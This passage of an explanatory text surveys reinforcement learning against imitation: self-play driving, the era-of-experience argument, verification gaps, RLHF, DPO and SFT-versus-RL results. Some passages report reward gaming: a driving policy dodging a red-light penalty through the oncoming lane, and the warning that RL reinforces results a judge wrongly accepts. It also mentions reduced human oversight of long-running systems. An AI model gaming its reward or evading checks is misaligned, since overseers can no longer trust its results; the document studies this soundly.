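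In a long simulation, the policy drove over three million kilometres on average between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. This comparison needs care because the simulated cars were all copies of one policy, set to put safety first, in the kind of world they had trained in. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't claim that the policy would do as well on a real road. The policy also receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so it doesn't have to recognize them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since trained a policy on images, using a method based on DAgger because RL would have needed too much experience.

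A first attempt to reproduce the approach had mixed results. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. On the CARLA benchmark, their better models scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on at most 630 years of driving, so scale may explain much of the difference.

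The simulator penalized a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the line, which no human driver had demonstrated. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, even if the designers didn't intend it.

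Physical robots can't practise for 9,500 years, so they usually start from demonstrations. For example, Amin and colleagues' laundry and espresso robots learned from recordings before they improved through real-world practice. This practice mostly makes robots faster and more reliable at a known task. It is too slow to search for a new strategy from scratch the way AlphaGo Zero did.

### The argument for an era of experience

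Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turn results like these into a general argument about AI. Silver led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Sutton is one of the founders of RL. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Imitating people can produce broad competence, but new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries lie outside what people have written down.
2. AI developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will.
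3. Further progress therefore needs data that get better as the learner does. Any fixed procedure for making data will fall behind, but a learner's own experience keeps pace with it.
4. The world offers plenty of signals to learn from, such as exam results, heart rates, error rates and the strength of a material.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts that AI systems will come to improve mainly by learning from their own experience, and that the data this produces will eventually far exceed human data. One of its examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs derived from human work and generated another hundred million by practising against a proof checker. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

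The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on *prejudgement*, in which an expert judges whether a proposed action seems good. A learner trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after the action. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from someone who eats the cake rather than from an expert who reads the recipe. They also suggest a second network that picks and combines grounded signals to suit each user's goal, and that adjusts when the user is dissatisfied.

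The first premise fits the evidence on imitation well, except that imitators can outperform their teachers by voting or by combining what several teachers know. Silver and Sutton assert the second premise, that progress from supervised learning is slowing, without giving figures. In their examples, experience added a great deal to human data but didn't replace it, which is a weaker conclusion than the essay's title suggests. AlphaProof started from human proofs, and R1-Zero started from trillions of tokens of mostly human text.

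The most practical objection is that trial and error can be dangerous, slow or expensive. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an AI could in principle learn by experience to control the magnets that keep protons on course in the Large Hadron Collider, but that a single error would send the beam into the wall and melt the pipe. Kyle Cranmer pointed out that RL works well when experiments are fast and practically free, and that even harmless physical experiments take time and money. Silver agreed that RL belongs in areas where a system can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.

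A simulator overcomes this objection only where someone can build an accurate one, which is easy for Go, possible for much of driving and very hard for the human body. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials are slow, and count this as a safety benefit because it would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. But it would limit the medical benefits they promise just as much.

The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that RL has done best in board games and some kinds of maths, and that it's less clear how well these results carry over to questions without a right answer. It observed that the reasoning models of the time were much better than their predecessors at maths, but not necessarily at creative tasks. Grounded rewards are meant to address this, but the essay's list of them includes profits and "likes", which a system could increase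 without serving anyone well.

Silver and Sutton also concede that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act on their own for long periods, and that reasoning less like a human's may be harder to interpret. They expect that people could gradually correct a bad reward as its effects became visible, but admit that this is not guaranteed. Gradual correction works only if the early effects are small enough to survive.

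### Conventions that self-play cannot find

In two-player games like Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that guarantees, against any opponent, at least the best result possible against the toughest one. A learner that finds this strategy by playing against itself doesn't need to know how people play.

There is no such guarantee in the board game Diplomacy. Seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. An attack on an equally strong defender fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit often belongs to a different player. Success therefore depends on having allies who correctly interpret one's moves. Seven copies of the same policy can settle on any habits that work among themselves, but those habits may baffle a human ally. A policy that does well among its copies may therefore do badly with six human players.

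Driving is a simpler case of the same problem. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes have been in variants of zero-sum games, while in traffic everyone can gain or lose together. Suppose two cars approach a junction, one on a main road and one on a side road. They avoid a crash if both follow the rule that the main road goes first, or if both follow the rule that the side road does. The two rules earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't steer self-play towards the one that people use.

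Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which two cars driven by copies of their policy would collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning the right of way, and on a real road the other driver would not know what to expect. A penalty for failing to yield might help, but Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded. They suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

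*Human-regularized RL* does this by adding a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Let τ be a policy cloned from people. The learner maximizes its expected return minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own policy and τ. For a single decision with known values Q, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\tau(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose that human drivers on the main road go first at the junction 95% of the time. The penalty is then 0.05λ for a policy that always goes first and 3λ for one that always waits. Both rules earn the same reward, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the human one. Starting training from the human-like policy also helps, because once all the copies have settled on the wrong rule, a car that switches alone will crash.

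The method needs surprisingly little human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play with and without recorded human driving. These are the results in traffic controlled by a standard driver model:

| Maps used for self-play | Human driving | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0.296 | 42.8% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 0.432 | 33.1% |
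| 100 | none | 0.577 | 28.9% |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 0.661 | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3 hours | 0.629 | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | none | 0.842 | 5.8% |

When a policy trained in self-play on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving cut at-fault collisions by about two fifths. Adding three hours helped less, and training on 1,000 maps without any human data helped far more than either. These figures measure only safety in simulated traffic, and a car can avoid collisions while still confusing the people around it. *SPACeR* (2025) describes such confusing behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. Instead of a small set of recordings, it uses a large model of human driving to reward the policy during self-play for behaving as a person might.

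The penalty also holds back discoveries. *TerraZero* argues that human regularization ties a policy to the recorded demonstrations when self-play could have explored beyond them. The formula applies the same weighting rule that raised D from 0.1% to 99%, but there each round started from the previous round's policy, while here the starting point is always the human copy. With λ = 0.1, the three-action policy therefore stops at the first round of the table, where it chooses D only 1.3% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.01 lets D reach 99%, but a reward difference of 0.03 is then enough to cancel a convention that 95% of drivers follow.

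## When results are easier to judge than to produce

In Go, the rules determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero got a reliable score after every game without human effort. Most tasks have no such rules, so someone has to judge the results. The *generation-verification gap* is how much harder it is to produce a good result than to recognize one. An expert giving demonstrations has to produce good results, whereas a judge only has to recognize them, so scores take less effort relative to demonstrations as the gap widens.

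### Large gaps, small gaps and reversed ones

You can verify a finished sudoku with 27 quick checks, confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once, but filling in the grid may require trying many candidates and backing out of many dead ends. Similarly, following a path through a maze takes a moment, but finding it may require searching the whole maze. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

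In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check the proof line by line. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, works this way. Finding a proof is much harder, because there are many possible next steps at each point and most of them lead nowhere.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei also lists tasks whose results are no easier to judge than to produce. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years.

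People can make results easier to judge by doing some work in advance. Once someone has solved a competition problem, checking later attempts against the answer is trivial. A good set of tests makes it similarly easy to check a program whose code would be tedious to read. The expert does this work once, and the learner can then make thousands of scored attempts.

### Five properties of a checkable task

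Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Five properties matter:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. One can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

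The competition problems used to train R1-Zero have the first four but not the last, because each answer is either right or wrong. Averaging over many attempts or problems does give a graded score.

Wei's main example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and scores them, worked on this problem. A slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score, so the search can improve a little at a time. Factoring a huge number also has the first four properties, but a nearly correct factor gets no credit, so the scores can't guide the search. A large gap between the difficulty of producing an answer and the difficulty of judging it makes attempts easy to score, but it doesn't make them more likely to succeed.

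Wei supports the law by noting that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. But Wei also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The law is a plausible generalization, but nobody has measured it directly.

### Judging a backflip

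People can also recognize good behaviour that they can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It would be hard to control the robot's joints by hand well enough to record a backflip, and it isn't clear how to write a formula that rewards one. But a person can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

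Three processes run side by side:

1. The robot practises, and RL trains its policy to maximize the reward that a reward model predicts.
2. A person compares pairs of clips from this practice, each one to two seconds long.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip. If the scores add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

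$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A difference of 1.1 between the totals corresponds to a 75% preference for the option with the higher total, and a difference of 0 to an even split. Chess ratings are used in much the same way to predict the winner from the difference between two players' ratings. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious.

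After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye, so there is no success rate to report.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) trained a learner using people's choices between pairs of short clips of its behavior. It tested this method on tasks with a known reward, which was hidden from the learner, so that the results could be compared with ordinary RL. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as RL with the true reward. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the learner never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game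 are confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of RL with the true reward. Random exploration rarely leads to overtaking another car, but the raters gave credit for any progress towards it.

People judged less than 1% of the learner's experience, and the reward model scored the rest. Without a reward model, someone would have had to watch hundreds or thousands of hours of play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, roughly as much as the $25 of computing for one Atari run. People had to keep making comparisons throughout training, though, because a reward model trained only on early behaviour often scored later behaviour wrongly.

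### Summaries that beat the demonstrations

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the same idea to language models at OpenAI. They first fine-tuned a model on about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by the person who posted it. Paid raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and a reward model was trained to predict their choices. Finally, they used RL to train the language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model kept these summaries similar to those the reward model had learned to judge.

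Raters compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half the time. A model trained only by imitation won 43% of the time, while a model a tenth of its size won 61% after training on human feedback. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which could have helped them. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred the larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

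Stiennon and colleagues attribute part of the problem with imitation to its loss function, which doesn't distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a harmless one, such as the choice of a synonym. The raters could tell the difference, but they agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. This task therefore lacks the first of Wei's properties, full agreement on what is good, but RL still improved the summaries.

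The experiment doesn't show whether judging was a better use of people's time than demonstrating. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, while the demonstrations came free from Reddit users who weren't trying to write exemplary summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations. They expected human feedback to have the greatest advantage on tasks where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time.

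### Two routes from the same comparisons

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on people's comparisons of the summaries, without a reward model or RL. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Like cloning, this is supervised learning from a fixed dataset, except that the data also include bad examples. The developers of the most capable models have mostly used a reward model and RL instead, which gives better results in most comparisons.

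Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain why this is puzzling. A reward model learns everything it knows about people's preferences from the comparisons. Suppose it trains on 1,000 comparisons and then scores a million new summaries. All those scores follow from the same 1,000 comparisons, so they contain no new information about what people like. The *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, says that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. (This applies only to learned judges. When a program runs a unit test on a new attempt, the result can tell the learner something that no earlier data contained.)

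Swamy and colleagues go further and prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to exactly the same policy. Suppose that people prefer summary 1 to summary 2 three times out of four. The reward model learns to score summary 1 higher by 1.1. The RL in this theorem maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice varied, and the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. That makes summary 1 three times as likely as summary 2. The direct route uses the log-probability of an answer as its score, so it also makes summary 1 three times as likely. In general, for a prompt x and an answer y,

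$$\pi^*_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

If r(x,y) is y's log-probability under some policy π given x, then e^r is π(y|x), and the best policy for this reward is π. The theorem holds for any amount of data, but it assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that reward models and policies can represent the same set of scoring rules. With additional assumptions, a similar result covers standard DPO, which penalizes moving away from a starting model.

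A related theorem covers a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. In its simplest form, the method has the same average update as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The extra term pushes down the probability of each of the model's attempts with equal weight, and these pushes cancel on average because the probabilities must sum to one.

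### Six explanations for the difference

In practice, the two routes give different results. Swamy and colleagues tested them on the Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and were trained on the same comparisons. For the longer route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair for DPO. Both routes therefore used the same training algorithm and settings, and differed only in their data.

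GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against human-written ones, and the longer route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. A round of the longer route even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons, without any new human feedback. A second pass of DPO over the original pairs did not help as much.

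One of the six explanations Swamy and colleagues considered is that a policy learns more from its own attempts. They object that the labels on those attempts come from a reward model trained only on the old data. Given the reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling any attempts. This argument assumes unlimited computation, so it doesn't rule out a practical benefit.

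The direct route might also do worse partly because it doesn't keep the policy close enough to its starting point, but this seems unlikely to be the full explanation. Both routes used the same form of penalty for moving away from that point in these experiments, and in earlier work, adding a stronger penalty to DPO closed only part of the performance gap.

Redundant data could still make the optimum easier to find, just as filling in a few more squares makes a sudoku easier even if the original clues already determined the solution. If so, more attempts should help, but when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts the policy summarized, the win rate barely changed.

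Reward models might make better use of varied data, and the original comparisons covered summaries from many models. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which every summary came from the fine-tuned starting model and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of the longer route still improved the DPO policy, but when it began from the starting model, it only matched DPO. With this dataset, DPO was already learning from the starting model's own attempts, so the result also fits the first explanation.

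A fifth explanation, that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers, describes their advantage without explaining where it comes from. They did generalize better, but they also predicted preferences better on familiar kinds of answers. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which gives one score to a whole summary, with one that had to build its score from the probabilities of individual tokens, as a policy does. The second was less accurate on held-out comparisons, and adding DPO's reference model made it worse still. The models came out in the same order when each had to pick the best of many new summaries.

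### How a simple judge narrows the search

The remaining explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that results can be easier to judge than to produce. Suppose a maze has 30 junctions with two exits each, and people prefer routes that reach a certain room, but the learner doesn't know which one. There are about a billion (2³⁰) combinations of turns, and each is a possible policy. If the goal could be any of 30 rooms, there are only 30 possible ways to judge a route, each with its own best set of turns. A few comparisons may be enough to identify the room. RL can then work out the turns by trying them, including at junctions that no comparison covered. A learner that fits its policy directly to the comparisons, without RL, has to learn the correct turn at every junction from them.

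In this example, computation replaces some of the human judgements that would otherwise be needed. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same happens with summaries. The first stage finds a simple judge that fits the comparisons, and the second finds a good policy for that judge. Together they search only the policies that are best for some simple judge, while the direct route searches all policies. A further theorem shows that if the direct route were restricted to the same small set, both routes would again give the same policy, provided that the second stage loses nothing. The only known practical way to impose this restriction is to train a reward model and then use RL.

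The reward models in these experiments were as large as the policies and could represent equally complicated rules, so the explanation must also assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to learn both. Swamy and colleagues cite a good deal of research that suggests this is true, but there is no agreed theory of why it happens.

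DPO has to learn a policy directly, which is harder than learning a reward, even though its loss looks like a reward model's. A policy's token probabilities correspond to Q-values, which take all later choices into account, while a reward scores only the finished answer. Taking a logarithm is enough to get Q-values from a policy, but getting a policy from a reward requires solving an RL problem.

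The researchers first checked whether summaries are in fact easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of many summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. They then tried to remove the gap in two ways, which should also remove the advantage of the longer route:

| Task | Why the gap should disappear | Advantage over DPO alone |
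|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries | With so few words, writing is hardly more complex than judging | about 1 percentage point at most |
| Matching the words of a reference summary | A judge that knows the reference could simply write it out | none |

DPO had not reached its limit on the second task, since another pass over the data improved its score slightly.

Both results fit the explanation, but each has another possible cause. A two-word summary leaves little room for improvement and almost no room for errors to accumulate. In the matching task, the reward model isn't given the reference summary for a new post, so its scores may just have been inaccurate. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their experiments covered one kind of writing and fairly small models.

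Several findings would count against it. The longer route should not have a clear advantage on other tasks where judging is as complex as producing. Its advantage should grow on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations or work by software agents. It should also disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would eventually show the right choice in every situation. The constant difference of 10 to 12 points doesn't contradict this last prediction, since the dataset may be far too small for the effect to appear, but it doesn't support it either. (Setlur and colleagues argue for learning from scores without assuming any such gap, as the next section explains.)

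### Is verification easier in general?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people overestimate how often results are easier to judge than to produce. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the idea to computer science. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But this only shows that checking is easier than solving among problems selected for being easy to check.

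Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would be hard, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a program that might or might not stop can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

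Wentworth answered that judging results works less well when someone is trying to fool the judge, because they will look for the cases the judge gets wrong. Reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. Writing secure software is also easier than verifying that a given program is secure, since one hidden flaw is enough to make it unsafe.

Christiano agreed that finding a hidden flaw is hard, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to inspect everything. But once someone points out the flaw, confirming it is usually easy, and AI systems could help with the search. Jan Leike, Christiano's coauthor on the backflip paper, similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person can confirm a bug reported by a language model much more easily than find it unaided. Another commenter objected that confirming one flaw after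 another never establishes that none are left.

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "generate". One commenter noted that it can mean solving a given problem, such as a sudoku, or inventing a problem with a known solution, as when writing any program that stops. Inventing such a problem can be easy even when checking is hard. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but it is hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. Training usually involves given problems, so the stopping program is a weak analogy for it. Security is a better analogy because a programmer can stick to simple methods that are known to be safe, while a judge has to evaluate whatever code is submitted.

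Christiano and Wentworth both make points that matter for RL. The designer of a verifier can follow Christiano's advice and give no reward to any result that isn't clearly correct. Lean, for example, rejects every proof with a step it can't check. But for essays or business plans, this rule would also reject most good results. Wentworth's adversary doesn't need bad intentions, since RL reinforces any result the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake (covered in a later section).

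In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes much of his wider disagreement with Christiano about AI to the question of whether verification is generally easy. If it were, people could delegate almost any task and check the results. The answer probably depends on the task, so measurements are more useful than a general rule.

### Measurements from 2026

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model is better at writing programs that check answers than at producing the answers itself. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent logic puzzles and write code to generate them and score answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on the 418 kinds of puzzle that remained after filtering. They compared three sources of reward: a checking program, an answer that Claude computed by writing and running code, and an answer that Claude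 reasoned out in words.

| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Claude's answer, in words | 68.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude's answer, from code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Checking program | 75.2% | 14.6% |

On the first benchmark, a collection of reasoning tasks, the checking programs gave a much larger improvement than Claude's answers in words. He et al. take this as evidence that results are easier to judge than to produce, because Claude had to solve each puzzle to answer it but only had to know the rules to write a checker. However, answers produced by code did almost as well as the checkers, so most of the benefit probably came from using code. On the harder benchmark, all three performed about equally.

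Some of the checkers also solve the puzzle themselves. In one puzzle, the model must find the path across a grid of numbers with the smallest total, and the checker computes that total and compares it with the model's answer. The computation is easy for a program and hard for a language model working in words, but both are solving the same problem. A sudoku checker, by contrast, can verify an answer without being able to solve the puzzle.

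*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) measures the gap between recalling a fact and recognizing it. A model may fail to name a country's capital but still recognize the right name when shown it. The paper distinguishes this gap from the computational gap in sudoku, where a solution is harder to find than to check, and from the aesthetic gap of someone who can recognize great prose but not write it.

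Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. The models learned to recognize the facts before they could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

The researchers then changed the answers and trained the models on the new ones. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to check a statement, they accepted both the old answer and the new one. Such a model would be a poor judge for RL because it would reward outdated answers as well as current ones.

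Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked GPT 5.4 about the scores of basketball games from 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. The first figure isn't directly comparable to the other two, since random guessing would get half the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores.

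A better measure is how much the judge could improve the model's own answers. If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers as accurately as those in the test and kept only the ones it accepted, about 87% of the kept answers would be correct instead of 50%. But the incorrect scores in the test were altered versions of the real ones. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to spot, because they were already plausible enough for it to generate.

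## Language models trained on solutions and on scores compared

When good solutions are available to copy, as they are for most school mathematics and much programming, it is less obvious what scoring a model's own attempts could add.

### A theorem about varied solutions

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two classes of method that start from the same language model, called the base model. A *verifier-free* method copies n correct solutions from an expert. A *verifier-based* method instead samples n solutions from the base model and gets a score for each one.

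The score rewards speed as well as correctness. Each solution has a budget of H tokens and gets one point for every token left when it reaches the right answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution that reaches the answer after 300 scores about 700, one that takes 900 scores about 100, and one that never reaches it scores zero.

The comparison depends on two properties of the base model. One is *heterogeneity*, which is how much the reward varies between solutions to the same problem:

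$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)}\,Q^E(s_h,a)\Big]$$

The variance measures how much the choice of one token changes the expected reward if the expert then finishes the solution. For the expert's own solutions, the sum equals the variance of the total reward. An expert who earns 700 on half of their attempts at a problem and 100 on the other half averages 400, with a σ of 300. An expert who always writes the same solution has a σ of 0.

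The other property is *anti-concentration*, which means that the base model has a fair chance of beating its own average reward by a given margin. Let c be the probability that an attempt earns at least the average plus σ√κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the base model's rewards and κ limits how far the expert may differ from the base model. If the base model's rewards are also 700 half the time and 100 otherwise, and κ is 0.5, an attempt has to earn at least 612. Half of the attempts earn 700, so c is 0.5.

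Varied solutions are hard to copy well because all of them are correct and nothing marks the quick ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for any copying method, there are experts for whom the shortfall is at least of order σ/√n, which can be as large as H/√n. This fits the earlier result that cloning learns more slowly from an expert who acts partly at random. For one simple scoring method, the shortfall is at most of order

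$$\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{H\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}$$

where |𝓡| is the number of verifiers the method can choose from and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The method finds all the verifiers that fit the n scores well, then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This is the same pessimism that offline RL uses.

Suppose the number of training solutions grows in step with the token budget, so that n = H. Ignoring constants and logarithms, training on solutions then loses √H points and training on scores loses 1, so the gap grows as √H. Each point is one token saved, and the gap grows more slowly than the budget. With a budget of 100 tokens, training on solutions loses 10 points, or 10% of the budget. With 10,000 tokens, it loses 100 points, or 1%.

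Kumar and colleagues compared upper limits on how badly cloning and offline RL can do, which left open whether cloning actually does as badly as its limit allows. This theorem gives a lower limit for every copying method, though only in the worst case. Unlike Swamy and colleagues' explanation, it doesn't assume that results are easier to judge than to produce.

### An expert close to the student

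The theorem does assume that the expert stays close to the base model π_b:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^E(y\mid x)}{\pi_b(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]\;\le\;\kappa$$

The left side is the χ² divergence. To see how restrictive this is, suppose the expert is the base model with its wrong answers filtered out. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the ratio is 1/p for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so the divergence is 1/p − 1. This is 1 for a problem the model solves half the time and 99 for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. If an expert always writes the same solution, and the model would produce it once in a million attempts, the divergence is about a million.

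Setlur and colleagues make this assumption because models tend to memorize demonstrations that are very different from what they would write themselves. Practitioners also often build demonstrations by filtering the base model's own samples, and the theorem describes that practice well. The theorem is much less informative about solutions from a stronger model or a human specialist, because it compares both kinds of learner with the best policy near the base model, and a distant expert may do far better than that policy.

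Setlur and colleagues also measured anti-concentration on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with κ set to 0.5, the divergence that results from keeping only the correct solutions of a model that is right two thirds of the time. About a quarter of the correct solutions cleared the threshold, so c is roughly a quarter of the model's accuracy. On a problem the model solves 1% of the time, c would be about 0.0025, and the factor 1/c would make the guarantee 400 times weaker than at c = 1.

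### Testing the theorem

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theorem on an artificial task, where a response is correct once it contains a hidden five-token sequence that depends on the prompt. The expert demonstrations were the base model's own correct responses. As the token budget grew, SFT fell further behind the expert, while RL against a learned verifier nearly matched the expert up to much larger budgets. When the researchers made the base model less varied, SFT did better than RL, mainly because the verifier had become less accurate.

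The maths experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They did not include online RL, which would have needed too much compute at long lengths. The verifier-based method was instead best-of-N, which samples many solutions, scores each with a trained verifier and keeps the best. This resembles the first step of RL, but it leaves the model unchanged and needs the verifier whenever someone uses the model. Best-of-N used test-time tokens about 8 times as efficiently as SFT, and training data about 6 times as efficiently. SFT did better on the minority of problems where the base model's solutions varied little.

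The demonstrations in this test were poor ones to copy. Setlur and colleagues made each one by joining a random number of the base model's wrong solutions to a correct one, so a model that copied them faithfully would also waste a random part of its budget. Their second test used s1, a model that had learned from the reasoning of a better teacher, Google's Gemini. Best-of-N with short answers beat s1 at equal test-time compute. Both results support using a verifier, but they don't measure what RL would add to a model that has learned from good solutions.

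### Training on one rule and testing on another

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) is the best-known direct comparison. It uses two tasks, each with a text version and a version with images. In the card game, the model gets four cards and must combine their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but in the test the model is told in the prompt that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. The directions use terms such as "north" and "east" during training, and terms such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

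Chu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then continued training it with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of compute. They also tested the models on changes in appearance, using red cards after training on black ones and cities around the world after training on New York.

| What changed in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
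| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction commands, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction commands, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The figures for direction commands are the accuracy of single steps.)

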